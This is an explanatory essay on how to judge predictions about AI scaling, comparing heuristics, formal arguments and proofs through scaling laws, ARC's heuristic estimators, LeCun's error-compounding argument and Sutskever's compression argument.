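# Epistemic standards for predictions that scaling will or will not advance AI: heuristics, formal arguments and proofs

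## What scaling-based predictions say and who disputes them

Scaling, in artificial intelligence (AI), means building systems with more computing power and more data. Many predictions about AI rely on it. Forecasters extend past trends in computing power, data and measured performance to predict what future systems will be able to do by certain years. Proponents of such predictions expect more computing power, data and training to bring large further gains in capability. Sceptics doubt that scaling will bring those gains, or doubt that the evidence supports the prediction. These doubts are separate, since someone can think the gains likely and still find the usual argument for them poor.

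### Compute, loss and the power law

Most of the dispute concerns language models. A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train it by running it on a large amount of text and adjusting the parameters to make the tokens that actually come next more probable. Developers of chatbots and coding agents then add further training stages. In one of these, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training procedure makes the behaviour that led to success more likely.

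Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimated training compute at about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. At that rate, training its largest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on a single pass over its largest dataset, with 23 billion tokens, would take about 2 × 10²⁰ operations.

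Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it did not see in training. Researchers calculate it by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, then averaging the results. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a probability of one tenth would have a loss of 2.30.

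Kaplan and colleagues trained many models, the smallest with only 768 parameters, and plotted loss against model size, dataset size and compute. Each time the points lay close to a power law, a relation in which multiplying one quantity by a given factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor too. A fitted formula of this kind is a scaling law. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, gives the basic form:

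L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

C is compute, A is a constant, and L∞ is a floor, the loss that would remain however much compute developers added. The loss above the floor is the reducible loss, and the exponent α sets how quickly it shrinks as compute grows. At an exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), about 0.89. Halving the reducible loss takes roughly a million times the compute. For example, if the floor is 1.5 and a model's loss is 2.5, ten times the compute would reduce the loss to about 2.39.

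Kaplan and colleagues found a compute exponent of about 0.050, but their formula has no floor, so ten times the compute multiplies the whole loss by about 0.89. Their exponent therefore can't be used unchanged in a formula that has a floor. They acknowledged that performance "must flatten out eventually before reaching zero loss".

Proponents point to the regularity of this relationship, which held across eight orders of magnitude of compute in the 2020 experiments, while sceptics point to how much compute each further step takes. Neither observation yet shows what a model with a loss of 2.39 can do that a model with a loss of 2.5 cannot.

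### From more compute to a date

A typical prediction gets from computing power to a calendar year in five steps:

1. Developers will train models with much more compute.
2. Loss will fall as the scaling law predicts.
3. Models with lower loss will score higher on tests of coding, mathematics and the like.
4. Models with higher scores will be able to do the corresponding real work.
5. At the rate at which compute and the rest are growing, this will happen by a certain year.

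Each link needs its own support, because evidence for one is only weak evidence for the next. If a forecaster gave each of the four links between these steps an 80% chance of holding, and treated them as independent, the whole chain would hold with a probability of about 41%. (The outcome could still come about by another route, so 41% is a verdict on the argument and not a forecast.)

The link from compute to loss has the best support because researchers have measured it directly. However, *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the scaling law as a local empirical model, not a universal theorem, because different experimental set-ups give different slopes. Kaplan and colleagues also found diminishing returns when either model size or data stayed fixed while the other grew, so a shortage of data would matter even to a developer with unlimited chips.

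Critics have long disputed the next step, from lower loss to higher test scores. In mid-2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, that scaling laws only describe how well a model predicts the next word. Users care about new abilities, and Narayanan and Kapoor argued that no comparable regularity governs when those appear. They are right about what the scaling experiments measured. Their argument removes one reason to be confident that new abilities will keep appearing, but it doesn't show that they will stop, and it doesn't affect the direct record of rising test scores.

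Much of the argument is now about how well benchmark scores predict performance on real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths inferred from benchmark scores with internal data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks AI agents complete for their own staff. For tasks that agents complete 80% of the time, the benchmark-based lengths were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's explanation is that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a machine can mark right or wrong. The exact ratios are uncertain because they depend on converting scores on one index into task lengths, and because some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam responds to. But a large gap would probably remain after corrections, and forecasters who infer real-world performance directly from benchmarks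 have to account for it.

Predicting a date also requires estimating how fast compute, data, money and better algorithms will keep coming. Every five years, Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence asks a panel of experts to assess the state of the field. According to *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026), the latest panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years but thinks the approach is running short of new high-quality data and costs too much. The panel expects the next phase to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. Its scepticism about one input is compatible with rapid progress from the others.

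Companies also name dates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that the company had met its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. The company's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This date is a target as much as a prediction, since OpenAI is spending money to meet it.

Some forecasters skip loss and extrapolate measured performance directly over time. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra did this in January 2026 for the length of software task that models can complete. Seven weeks later, Cotra reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecasts already felt "much too conservative". This method avoids the difficulty of relating loss to scores, but it doesn't explain why the trend should hold.

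### The range of positions

*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) breaks the boldest current view into three claims. The first is that within a few years AI will probably automate most of the work of building better AI, a feedback loop known as recursive self-improvement. The second is that this loop will quickly produce systems far more capable than the most capable humans at virtually every cognitive task. The third is that those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive, perhaps by fitting a century of technological progress into a decade. Scaling trends bear mostly on the first claim. The other two need premises about feedback and economies that no scaling law contains.

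In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) distinguish "transformationalists", who expect continued AI development to change society profoundly, from "skeptics", who do not believe that AI can or will live up to such expectations. They then divide each camp into strong and weak according to how certain its members are. Strong transformationalists think the change is inevitable. The main example is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects human and artificial intelligence to merge in the mid-2040s and has called this our "destiny". Weak transformationalists think the change is likely if certain conditions hold. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named two such conditions, that current technological trends continue and that superintelligence turns out to be feasible.

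A weak proponent in this sense can still give a very early date. In *AI #195*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) writes that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue, but adds that they might not.

Strong sceptics reject this kind of forecasting altogether. Some, like the philosopher John Searle, have argued that intelligence cannot exist outside biology. Others, like the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, hold that nobody can make meaningful long-range predictions about technology, or that shorter-range predictions deserve priority. Weak sceptics make forecasts too, but reach different conclusions. Theodore Modis, whose early research supplied much of the data in Kurzweil's best-known book, thinks that Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of a curve that will level off for endless growth.

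Fisher and Severini's camps disagree about society and the long run, but sceptics about scaling often make a narrower claim. AI Snake Oil wrote in 2024 that there was "virtually no chance that scaling alone will lead to AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence, a system that could do any economically valuable job as well as a person. That claim depends heavily on what "alone" excludes. Developers have since relied heavily on reinforcement learning and on letting models reason for longer. Both use more compute, so people can reasonably disagree about whether the gains count as scaling. The scaling hypothesis is the claim that scaling up existing kinds of learning system keeps producing more capable ones, and it has weaker and stronger versions for the same reason.

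The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, one of the best-known sceptics, now bases much of his argument on reliability and money. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) accepts that models may be improving but doubts they will improve fast enough to justify the trillions investors are putting in. This objection would still apply to a model that passed every test in the chain above if running it cost more than customers would pay.

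Others accept that AI is becoming more capable but expect its effects to come slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor took this position in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), where they compared AI to electricity and the internet. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but the consequences to arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years, and someone has to reform them before patients see the benefit.

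Williams's position is close to theirs and sympathetic to a "responsible" scepticism that acknowledges the progress but doubts its predicted speed and scale. Williams also concedes that none of the sceptical arguments is decisive, so the bold view may turn out to be right.

### Disagreements that more data would not settle

Some of this dispute has little to do with how language models work. Fisher and Severini trace it to three questions that everyone in the debate answers, explicitly or implicitly: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, and whether we could recognise it if it did; over what time span it makes sense to predict technology; and whether innovation will outpace bottlenecks, keep pace with them or fall behind. Two people could accept every published scaling curve and still disagree about AI in 2050, because one thinks history shows accelerating progress and the other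 thinks it shows a series of booms that ended.

Fisher and Severini go further and hold that the answers are not open to scientific proof. This seems fair for the broad versions of the questions. The broad version of the third, whether innovation will outrun bottlenecks over the coming century, is close to a matter of temperament. But anyone can check a version with a measure and a deadline, such as whether models will reach a stated score by a stated month. Fisher and Severini leave room for this in their introduction, where they treat resource limits and "computational plateaus" as technical matters. A good part of the scaling dispute is about questions that can be checked this way.

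### Where AI stands in late 2026

Claims about what AI cannot do go out of date fast, and many still in circulation describe models from 2023 or 2024. In November 2026 the strongest public models included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. During 2026 AI systems found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software and, as Williams notes, one helped a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from the evaluation organisation METR, adds that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

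Results in the same update are weaker on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that, by OpenAI's internal figures, its agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models. When Kapoor and colleagues had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

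AI has also begun to affect the speed of its own development, which complicates any forecast that counts only chips and data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the speed-up. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

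People on every side therefore make claims about each step in the reasoning from a fitted curve to a predicted year, supporting them with anything from a rule of thumb to a theorem. What standard of support should each claim meet?

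## How a heuristic, a formal argument and a proof differ

A proof derives a mathematical statement from accepted axioms and leaves no step to judgement. A formal argument is a valid derivation from stated premises, usually about a mathematical model of a real system. A heuristic is reasoning that gives a best guess, which an overlooked consideration may overturn.

Heuristics, formal arguments and proofs can fail in different ways. A proof fails only if its derivation contains an error, which a computer can check for. A formal argument can also fail because one of its premises is false. A heuristic can fail even when every premise is true and every step is careful, because it leaves something out. All three may consist of a few lines of algebra, so they can be hard to tell apart on the page.

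### Verifiers and estimators

In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) compared proofs with heuristic arguments by asking what kind of computer program could judge each. All three worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for ways to make advanced AI safe.

A proof verifier takes a statement and a purported proof. It outputs "true" or "false" if the proof is valid and a question mark if it isn't, because an invalid proof leaves open whether the statement is true. Mathematicians already use such programs. A heuristic estimator would take a statement and a set of arguments and output a probability, even with no arguments, then revise it as arguments were added. It would need the whole set because a second argument may undercut the first, whereas one valid proof is enough to settle whether the statement is true.

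Most of the guesswork in the arguments they study comes from a single assumption, the presumption of independence. Write E[X] for the expected value of a quantity X. If nobody knows anything about how X and Y are related, the default estimate is

E[XY] = E[X] · E[Y]

Treating two events as independent means multiplying their probabilities to get the chance that both happen. Christiano and colleagues credit the mathematician Terence Tao with setting out the idea in much the same form. They point out that assuming independence is the only step in their examples that isn't ordinary deduction. One example is a frictionless pool table with 15 balls placed at random on the left half and set moving in random directions. Tracking all the balls together exactly is hopeless. If the balls are treated as independent, each has almost exactly a 50% chance of being on either side after 20 seconds, so the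 chance that most are on the left is also almost exactly 50%.

### Twin primes

Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. By the prime number theorem, a random whole number up to N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N. Nobody can easily calculate the probability that x and x + 2 are both prime, so the heuristic multiplies:

1/ln N × 1/ln N = 1/(ln N)²

There are N numbers to try, so we expect about N/(ln N)² twin prime pairs up to N. This estimate grows without limit as N grows. If we treat each pair as an independent event, the probability that there are infinitely many is 1.

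The argument could still be wrong by chance, or because x and x + 2 are related in a way it missed. Between 10,000 and 10,100 the method predicts about one twin pair and there are four, which is high but not reason enough to abandon the method. Some relations between x and x + 2 are easy to find. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. But a prime x above 3 is not a multiple of 3, which makes x + 2 more likely to be a multiple of 3. The chance that x + 2 is not divisible by 3 falls from 2/3 to 1/2, a factor of 3/4. Together these two corrections multiply the estimate by 1.5, and similar corrections for 5, 7 and every larger prime bring the total factor to about 1.32. The estimate therefore rises by about 30%, which doesn't change the conclusion.

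The original reasoning, applied to pairs (x, x + 1), again predicts about N/(ln N)² prime pairs and assigns probability 1 to there being infinitely many. This is false, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair.

Christiano and colleagues conclude that the probability attached to a heuristic measures only the uncertainty from chance, not the risk that someone will notice a consideration that changes the calculation. The same is true of forecasts. The 41% calculated earlier for an argument with four links, each 80% likely to hold, also assumed that the links were independent. Depending on how they are related, the chance that all four hold could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. A forecaster who reports 41% should also say how likely it is that the links share a cause of failure, such as a collapse in investment, though there is no formula for calculating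 that probability.

A proof removes this second kind of doubt. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Alignment Research Center, June 2026) gives an example. Score each whole number +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The heuristic presumption is that the two scores are equally common, which would make the average score up to N approach zero as N grows. Mathematicians have proved that it does, so no later observation can overturn it.

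### Attempts to make heuristics precise

Proof became much more useful once logicians had written down its rules. Christiano and colleagues hoped to do the same for heuristic arguments, and proposed six properties that a good estimator should have:

- Its estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Its estimates add up, so the estimate for aX + bY is a times the estimate for X plus b times the estimate for Y.
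- It respects proofs. If someone can prove that a quantity is at least zero, an argument exists that keeps the estimate from going below zero.
- Irrelevant arguments don't change the estimate.
- Repeating or reordering arguments doesn't change it either.
- If no argument gives a reason to think X and Y are related, the estimate for XY is the product of the two separate estimates.

Simple estimators readily violate even these seemingly modest requirements. For example, one estimator always guesses the midpoint between the proved upper and lower bounds. Suppose A and B are each either 0 or 1, and nobody can prove anything more about them. The estimator gives each of the four possible combinations a probability of one half, so the probabilities add up to 2. They should add up to 1, because exactly one combination must hold.

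The three researchers knew of no estimator that met all six conditions, and they could state the fourth and sixth only informally. They also did not require that every valid argument improve the estimate, though a reader might expect this. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and the estimate for their sum is 0. A proof that A = +1 moves the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the valid argument has made the estimate worse. Someone who searches for true but misleading arguments will usually find some. A list of individually sound points is therefore weaker evidence than it looks in a public dispute, where each side chooses what to present.

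In a follow-up, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues added the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it could predict that an estimate was too low, it should already have raised that estimate. They illustrate this with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before any calculation, each digit has an expected value of 4.5, so the estimate is 90. Learning that the first digit is 5 moves it to 90.5, and the full calculation gives 78, a fall that the estimator had no basis for predicting at the start. They also found obstacles to meeting this standard. For one family of problems, computing estimates of a simple form that meet a version of it is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting problems that computer scientists believe no efficient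 algorithm can solve.

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned to a narrower goal, described in its *Competing with sampling*, of estimating a neural network's average output better than sampling, which runs the network on random inputs. A neural network is the kind of program that underlies language models, and consists of layers of simple arithmetic with adjustable parameters called weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) achieves this goal for simple networks with random weights. Its method approximates the distribution of the values inside the first layer, uses that to calculate the distribution in the next, and continues to the output, without running the network on any input. The paper proves that, for a fixed number of layers, the method is faster than sampling by a factor equal to the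 network's width, provided the network is wide enough and the required error is small enough.

Training starts from random weights, and trained networks remain the hard part. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explains that the very patterns its method ignores can become important through training. Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that anyone can measure how often OpenAI's GPT-5.6 solves random mathematics problems, but nobody can deduce that rate from how the model works. He puts the chance that ARC reaches its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. For now, the two sides of the scaling dispute have no agreed procedure for weighing their heuristics.

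### Deduction, induction and rules of thumb

People use the word "heuristic" for at least three kinds of reasoning. One is defeasible deduction, such as the twin-prime estimate, which calculates from the structure of the problem and fills gaps with default assumptions that later findings may overturn. Another is induction from a trend, which assumes that unobserved cases will resemble observed ones. A third is the rule of thumb, short advice that people follow because it has tended to work, usually with no stated range or error rate.

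An example from the Alignment Research Center shows how far a heuristic and a formal argument can diverge. In it, a program takes any string of 100 ones and zeros as input. A rough look at the program's structure suggests that its output averages 0, but it outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Someone reasoning by induction estimates the average at 1, assuming the tested inputs are representative. An estimator restricted to deduction applies the test results only to those 100 inputs, out of 2¹⁰⁰ possible ones, so its estimate is 100/2¹⁰⁰, which is almost zero. Most people would choose the inductive estimate here, and they would usually be right. But induction shows only that there is probably some reason for the pattern, not what the reason is, so it gives little guidance about when the pattern might stop.

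Scaling laws are induction in this sense, and so is extending any trend in measured performance. Sceptics who object that such extrapolations "lack a mechanism" are correctly describing them as inductive, but they still need a reason to expect the next cases to differ from the earlier ones.

The best-known rule of thumb in the field is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson". *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) summarises it as the claim that general methods using large amounts of compute have beaten methods built on human knowledge in one domain after another, including chess, Go and speech recognition. The lesson began as an induction from about seventy years of cases. It becomes a rule of thumb when someone cites it as a reason to expect a particular result by a particular year, and the right question is then how often it has failed.

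### Getting from a theorem to a real AI system

A theorem about AI usually has the form "any system that meets conditions A has property B". To conclude that a real AI system has property B, one also needs a bridge premise, the empirical claim that a real system satisfies the assumptions of a theorem or model, in this case conditions A. Bridge premises have to be checked by observation, because what text people have written and what a particular training run produced can't be derived from axioms. If the theorem is certain and the bridge premise is 60% likely, the argument supports its conclusion to about 60%, however difficult the proof is.

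Theorists prove things about simpler neural networks or idealised data, even though a real network, unlike the material objects that physicists model, already consists of mathematics and code. Nguyen makes this comparison with physics in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* and explains why a network's mathematical form helps little. Networks contain millions or trillions of parameters in deeply nested formulas, and they learn from messy data that doesn't fit the assumptions of a tractable theorem.

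Even the theorems of Wu and colleagues need a bridge premise to apply to practical networks. They cover networks whose layers apply polynomial functions, as the width goes to infinity. Most practical networks use other functions, and all have a finite width. Wu and colleagues therefore ran their method on networks of width 256 with ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The method beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of compute, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. This supports the bridge premise for networks of that kind, but the experiment did not test language models.

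Some theories have been more useful in practice. Nguyen cites work on networks of infinite width, which led to successful predictions of how developers should adjust settings such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) as models grow. Theorems meant to show limits on AI should also be used to make predictions that can be tested on real models.

Nguyen also separates three kinds of rigour, which helps to explain why proponents and sceptics so often think the other side careless. Conceptual rigour means using terms such as "intelligence" clearly and consistently. Epistemic rigour concerns whether scientific results can be reproduced, predicted and explained. Operational rigour concerns whether a system works reliably, and developers pursue it with benchmarks and testing. Operational rigour builds on an established theory in aircraft design, but Nguyen argues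 that it has replaced theory in AI. A proponent who cites test scores is relying on operational rigour, and a sceptic who complains that nobody can define understanding is asking for conceptual rigour. Both can be right, because a program can score well and work even when nobody can explain its score or clearly define the terms used to describe it.

### LeCun's argument that errors compound

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, a longtime critic of language models, has offered sceptics one of their most quoted arguments. It concerns autoregressive models, which write one token at a time, each chosen in the light of those before it. Let e be the probability that any given token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. Then the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is

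P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.01, this is 0.37 after 100 tokens and 0.00004 after 1,000.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, traces the most-cited version to LeCun's 2022 position paper. The formula reached a wide audience in 2023. Posts on a Japanese web page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, show that LeCun used it in an opening statement at a New York University debate on whether language models need sensory grounding. According to the posts, training can make e smaller but can't eliminate the problem. That May, LeCun predicted a very short shelf life for autoregressive language models, with a horizon of five years, according to the notes in *Summary of Yann LeCun's talk at Northeastern* (2023). In a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), LeCun repeated the formula and called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

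The formula applies the presumption of independence n times. LeCun has sometimes stated this assumption. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes a slide with the words "assuming independence of errors", which the Harvard slide lacks. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, reports that LeCun called this a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, who asked whether the process might correct itself.

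Miranda finds nothing wrong with the algebra and lists three premises behind it: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and a model can't recover from an error. How much these bridge premises matter depends on what counts as an error, and e can be read in two ways.

On one reading, e covers every error, including a wrong number that the model corrects two lines later. The formula is then wrong for any model that can correct its errors. Miranda suggests a simple alternative in which a model is either on track or off track and has some chance of returning after it goes off. If a model goes off track with probability 0.01 per step and returns with probability 0.1, its chance of being on track levels off at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01), or about 91%.

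On the other reading, e covers only fatal errors, after which no continuation could make the answer correct. Recovery is then impossible by definition, and the errors needn't be independent. If eₜ is the chance of a fatal error at step t, given that none has happened before, the probability of a correct answer is exactly (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)…(1 − eₙ). But eₜ need not stay constant at 1%. If it fell as 0.01/t², the product would never drop below 0.98. Exponential decay comes from assuming a steady rate of fatal errors, which writing one token at a time doesn't imply.

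Finding out whether models correct their own mistakes takes experiments, and the answer has changed. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) described models as unable to alter text they had already produced, so that early errors carried forward. In one example, a pen and a pencil cost $2.50 together, the pen costs $2 less than the pencil, and the model has to give the price of the pen before explaining. If it gives the wrong price, it can't go back and change it. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) conjectured that models failed to correct mistakes immediately because their training text contained few examples of anyone doing so, and tested the effect of adding examples. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), researchers inserted errors into models' reasoning. All the models tested corrected some of the errors, including models whose developers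 had not advertised the ability, but all except the reasoning model R1 still lost a meaningful amount of accuracy.

So models can recover from early errors, but not completely. When a model reasons at length before giving a final answer, a later sentence can make an earlier mistake harmless. Some researchers still describe the problem in LeCun's terms, and *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) holds that the model itself cannot roll back an early error. That is literally true, since a model doesn't delete its tokens.

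The assumption of a constant error rate is also doubtful. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that a small share of key tokens accounts for most of the risk of error. Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens, of which 20 are key tokens with a 1% error rate and the rest have a 0.001% error rate. The chance of a fully correct answer is then about 81%, compared with 0.004% under LeCun's formula if every token has a 1% error rate. This improvement depends on the number of key tokens growing slowly as answers get longer. If the number grows in proportion to length, the chance of a correct answer still decays exponentially, but at a lower rate.

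Dependence between errors can also support LeCun's argument. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes a model in which each error raises the chance of later ones. With a starting rate of 0.1% and a context effect of 0.01, the error rate at step 300 would be about 2%, twenty times the starting rate. The paper presents the model as an intuition and doesn't fit it to data. Such dependence would make recovery harder, but it wouldn't change the chance of a flawless answer, which depends only on the error rate when everything so far is correct.

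A success on one long task can't refute LeCun's formula, because a small enough e fits any single result. OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. If such a task took 100,000 tokens, the formula would give that success rate with an e of about 8 in a million, which is not absurd. Miranda proposes a better test, which is to measure success at many lengths and see whether the constant-rate formula or the recovery model fits the curve. How small e can become would also matter in practice. At one in a million, an answer could run to almost 700,000 tokens before its chance of being correct fell to half.

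LeCun's argument was a reasonable first guess in 2023, but he was wrong to call the problem unfixable, because the presumption of independence can't establish that. His Harvard slides also listed reasoning, planning, mathematics and tool use among the things such models are not good for, and progress since then has made much of that list outdated. His defenders could reply that long reasoning, reinforcement learning and external checkers amount to the redesign he asked for. That reply would defend his wording but abandon his prediction that the basic approach would soon be obsolete.

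*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) raises a stronger worry than compounding errors, which is that training on next-token prediction may not teach a model to plan in the first place. Compounding errors only show how a model might fail to carry out a plan, so a model that corrects its own errors might still not have learned to plan. The paper also finds a gap in a common reply to LeCun, that any distribution over texts can be written as a product of next-token probabilities. This is a theorem about what an autoregressive model could represent, and it doesn't establish what training will find.

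### Sutskever's argument that prediction requires a model of the world

In a 2023 interview, Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave proponents their best-known argument, that a model can predict the next token well only if it understands "the underlying reality" that produced the token. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, who quote the passage, report that Sutskever developed the argument in a talk at the Simons Institute the same year, linking prediction to compression. They call this view the compression hypothesis.

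Its mathematical core is sound. A model that gives the next token a high probability can be used to store the text in fewer bits, so lowering the loss is equivalent to improving compression. A model also provably reaches the lowest possible average loss only if its probabilities match the true frequencies in every context that occurs. For instance, a perfect predictor of chess transcripts would have to give illegal moves no more probability than they have in the transcripts, and an obvious way to do that is to keep track of the board.

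The step from there to real models is heuristic, partly because no real model is a perfect predictor and average loss can hide a missing ability. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on a hard piece of reasoning. A model that can do the reasoning gives the right token a probability close to 1, while one that can't gives it a probability of one tenth, for a loss of 2.30 on that token. Averaged over the whole text, this failure adds only 0.00023 to the loss. In the earlier worked example, ten times the compute lowered loss by 0.11, which is several hundred times as much. A model can therefore have an excellent loss and still lack the ability. Proponents can use the same calculation to argue that once a model has learned everything easy, it can only lower its loss further by improving on such tokens. That is a reason to expect further abilities eventually, but it doesn't show which abilities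 will appear or when.

A model may also predict well by using a shortcut. Nguyen describes image classifiers that recognise cows much more readily on grass than on a beach. Grass is a good clue in ordinary photographs, so a classifier can score well on new ones without having learned what makes something a cow. More varied data makes this shortcut less useful, but nobody has shown that it removes every shortcut. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin object to a similar step. Supporters cite theoretical results that good predictors converge to the "simplest" adequate model, then assume that the simplest model is a simulation of the physical world. That assumption is an extra premise, and specialists dispute whether the relevant notions of simplicity even support the statistical guarantees.

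LeCun doubts that text contains enough information about the world. In the Harvard slides, he says that language models have "limited knowledge of the underlying reality", and compares the 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text used to train one with the 1.1 × 10¹⁵ bytes, about 50 times as much, that reach a child's brain through the eyes in four years. But this comparison counts raw bytes, and what a child sees from moment to moment is far more repetitive than text, so it can't show that text leaves out what matters.

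How to judge Sutskever's claim depends on what "understand" means. Nguyen distinguishes people who judge understanding by behaviour from those who require the right internal organisation and those who require a connection to perception and action. A forecast of capability needs only the behavioural sense. By that standard, the record since 2023 favours Sutskever over LeCun, though text prediction can't explain all of the improvement because developers added reinforcement learning and other training. Showing that models have the right internal organisation would require evidence from inside them. Nguyen notes that researchers still disagree about whether networks trained on board games, which are far simpler than language models, contain even a partial model of the world.

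## Which versions of the scaling hypothesis can be tested

A hypothesis is falsifiable if some possible observation would count as evidence that it is false. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin asked in 2024 whether the scaling hypothesis meets this condition, and concluded that one version does and another doesn't. The weak scaling hypothesis is that a model's loss on held-out data falls as a power law of training compute. The strong scaling hypothesis is that new abilities emerge as the loss falls. Their argument runs as follows:

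1. The weak hypothesis is falsifiable, because researchers can measure loss and see whether a power law fits.
2. It is of little interest by itself, because people care about what models can do.
3. The strong hypothesis is about what models can do, but its supporters hold that abilities emerge suddenly and unpredictably.
4. Someone who doesn't specify which abilities will emerge, or when, has made no claim that an observation could contradict.
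5. The strong hypothesis is therefore not falsifiable in its current form.

Two further criticisms of the strong hypothesis are that sudden jumps in ability may come from how researchers score the tests, and that nobody has a good theory of what a test of machine ability should measure.

### The weak hypothesis

The weak hypothesis would fail if loss stopped falling as compute grew, which some sceptics expect. But a power law with adjustable constants can be refitted to many disappointing results. In the earlier example, with a floor of 1.5 and an exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute should reduce a loss of 2.50 to 2.39. If developers measured 2.48 instead, a supporter could raise the floor to 2.3, keep the same exponent, and fit both points. Earlier measurements limit how far the floor can be moved, but possibly only loosely if they all lie well above it. The test is strict only if forecasters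 publish their constants before the training run.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin don't settle on constants either. They give the exponent, without its minus sign, as 0.07 to 0.35 in one passage and 0.1 to 0.35 in another. Ten times the compute would cut the reducible loss by 15% at an exponent of 0.07 and by 55% at 0.35. Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.050 for language models, which is outside both ranges, so anyone who treated either range as part of the hypothesis would have to call the hypothesis false already.

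The claim that the weak hypothesis is uninteresting is too strong. As Rushing and Gomez-Lavin themselves explain, developers use scaling laws to compare designs on small models and to divide a compute budget between model size and data. A developer about to pay for a large training run has good reason to care whether the curve will hold. But Rushing and Gomez-Lavin are right that inferring abilities from loss requires a further premise, such as Sutskever's claim that good prediction requires understanding.

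### The strong hypothesis

Whether the scaling hypothesis can be tested depends largely on what "emerge" means. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin start from a 2022 definition by Wei and colleagues, under which an ability is emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They find this too broad, because almost everything a child learns would count. They prefer two criteria from a 2023 paper by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo: the ability appears sharply, going from almost undetectable to near its maximum, and it is hard to predict when this will happen.

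The argument relies heavily on making unpredictability part of the definition, so the hypothesis's lack of exact predictions is unsurprising. A proponent could drop that criterion and claim only that larger models will be able to do more.

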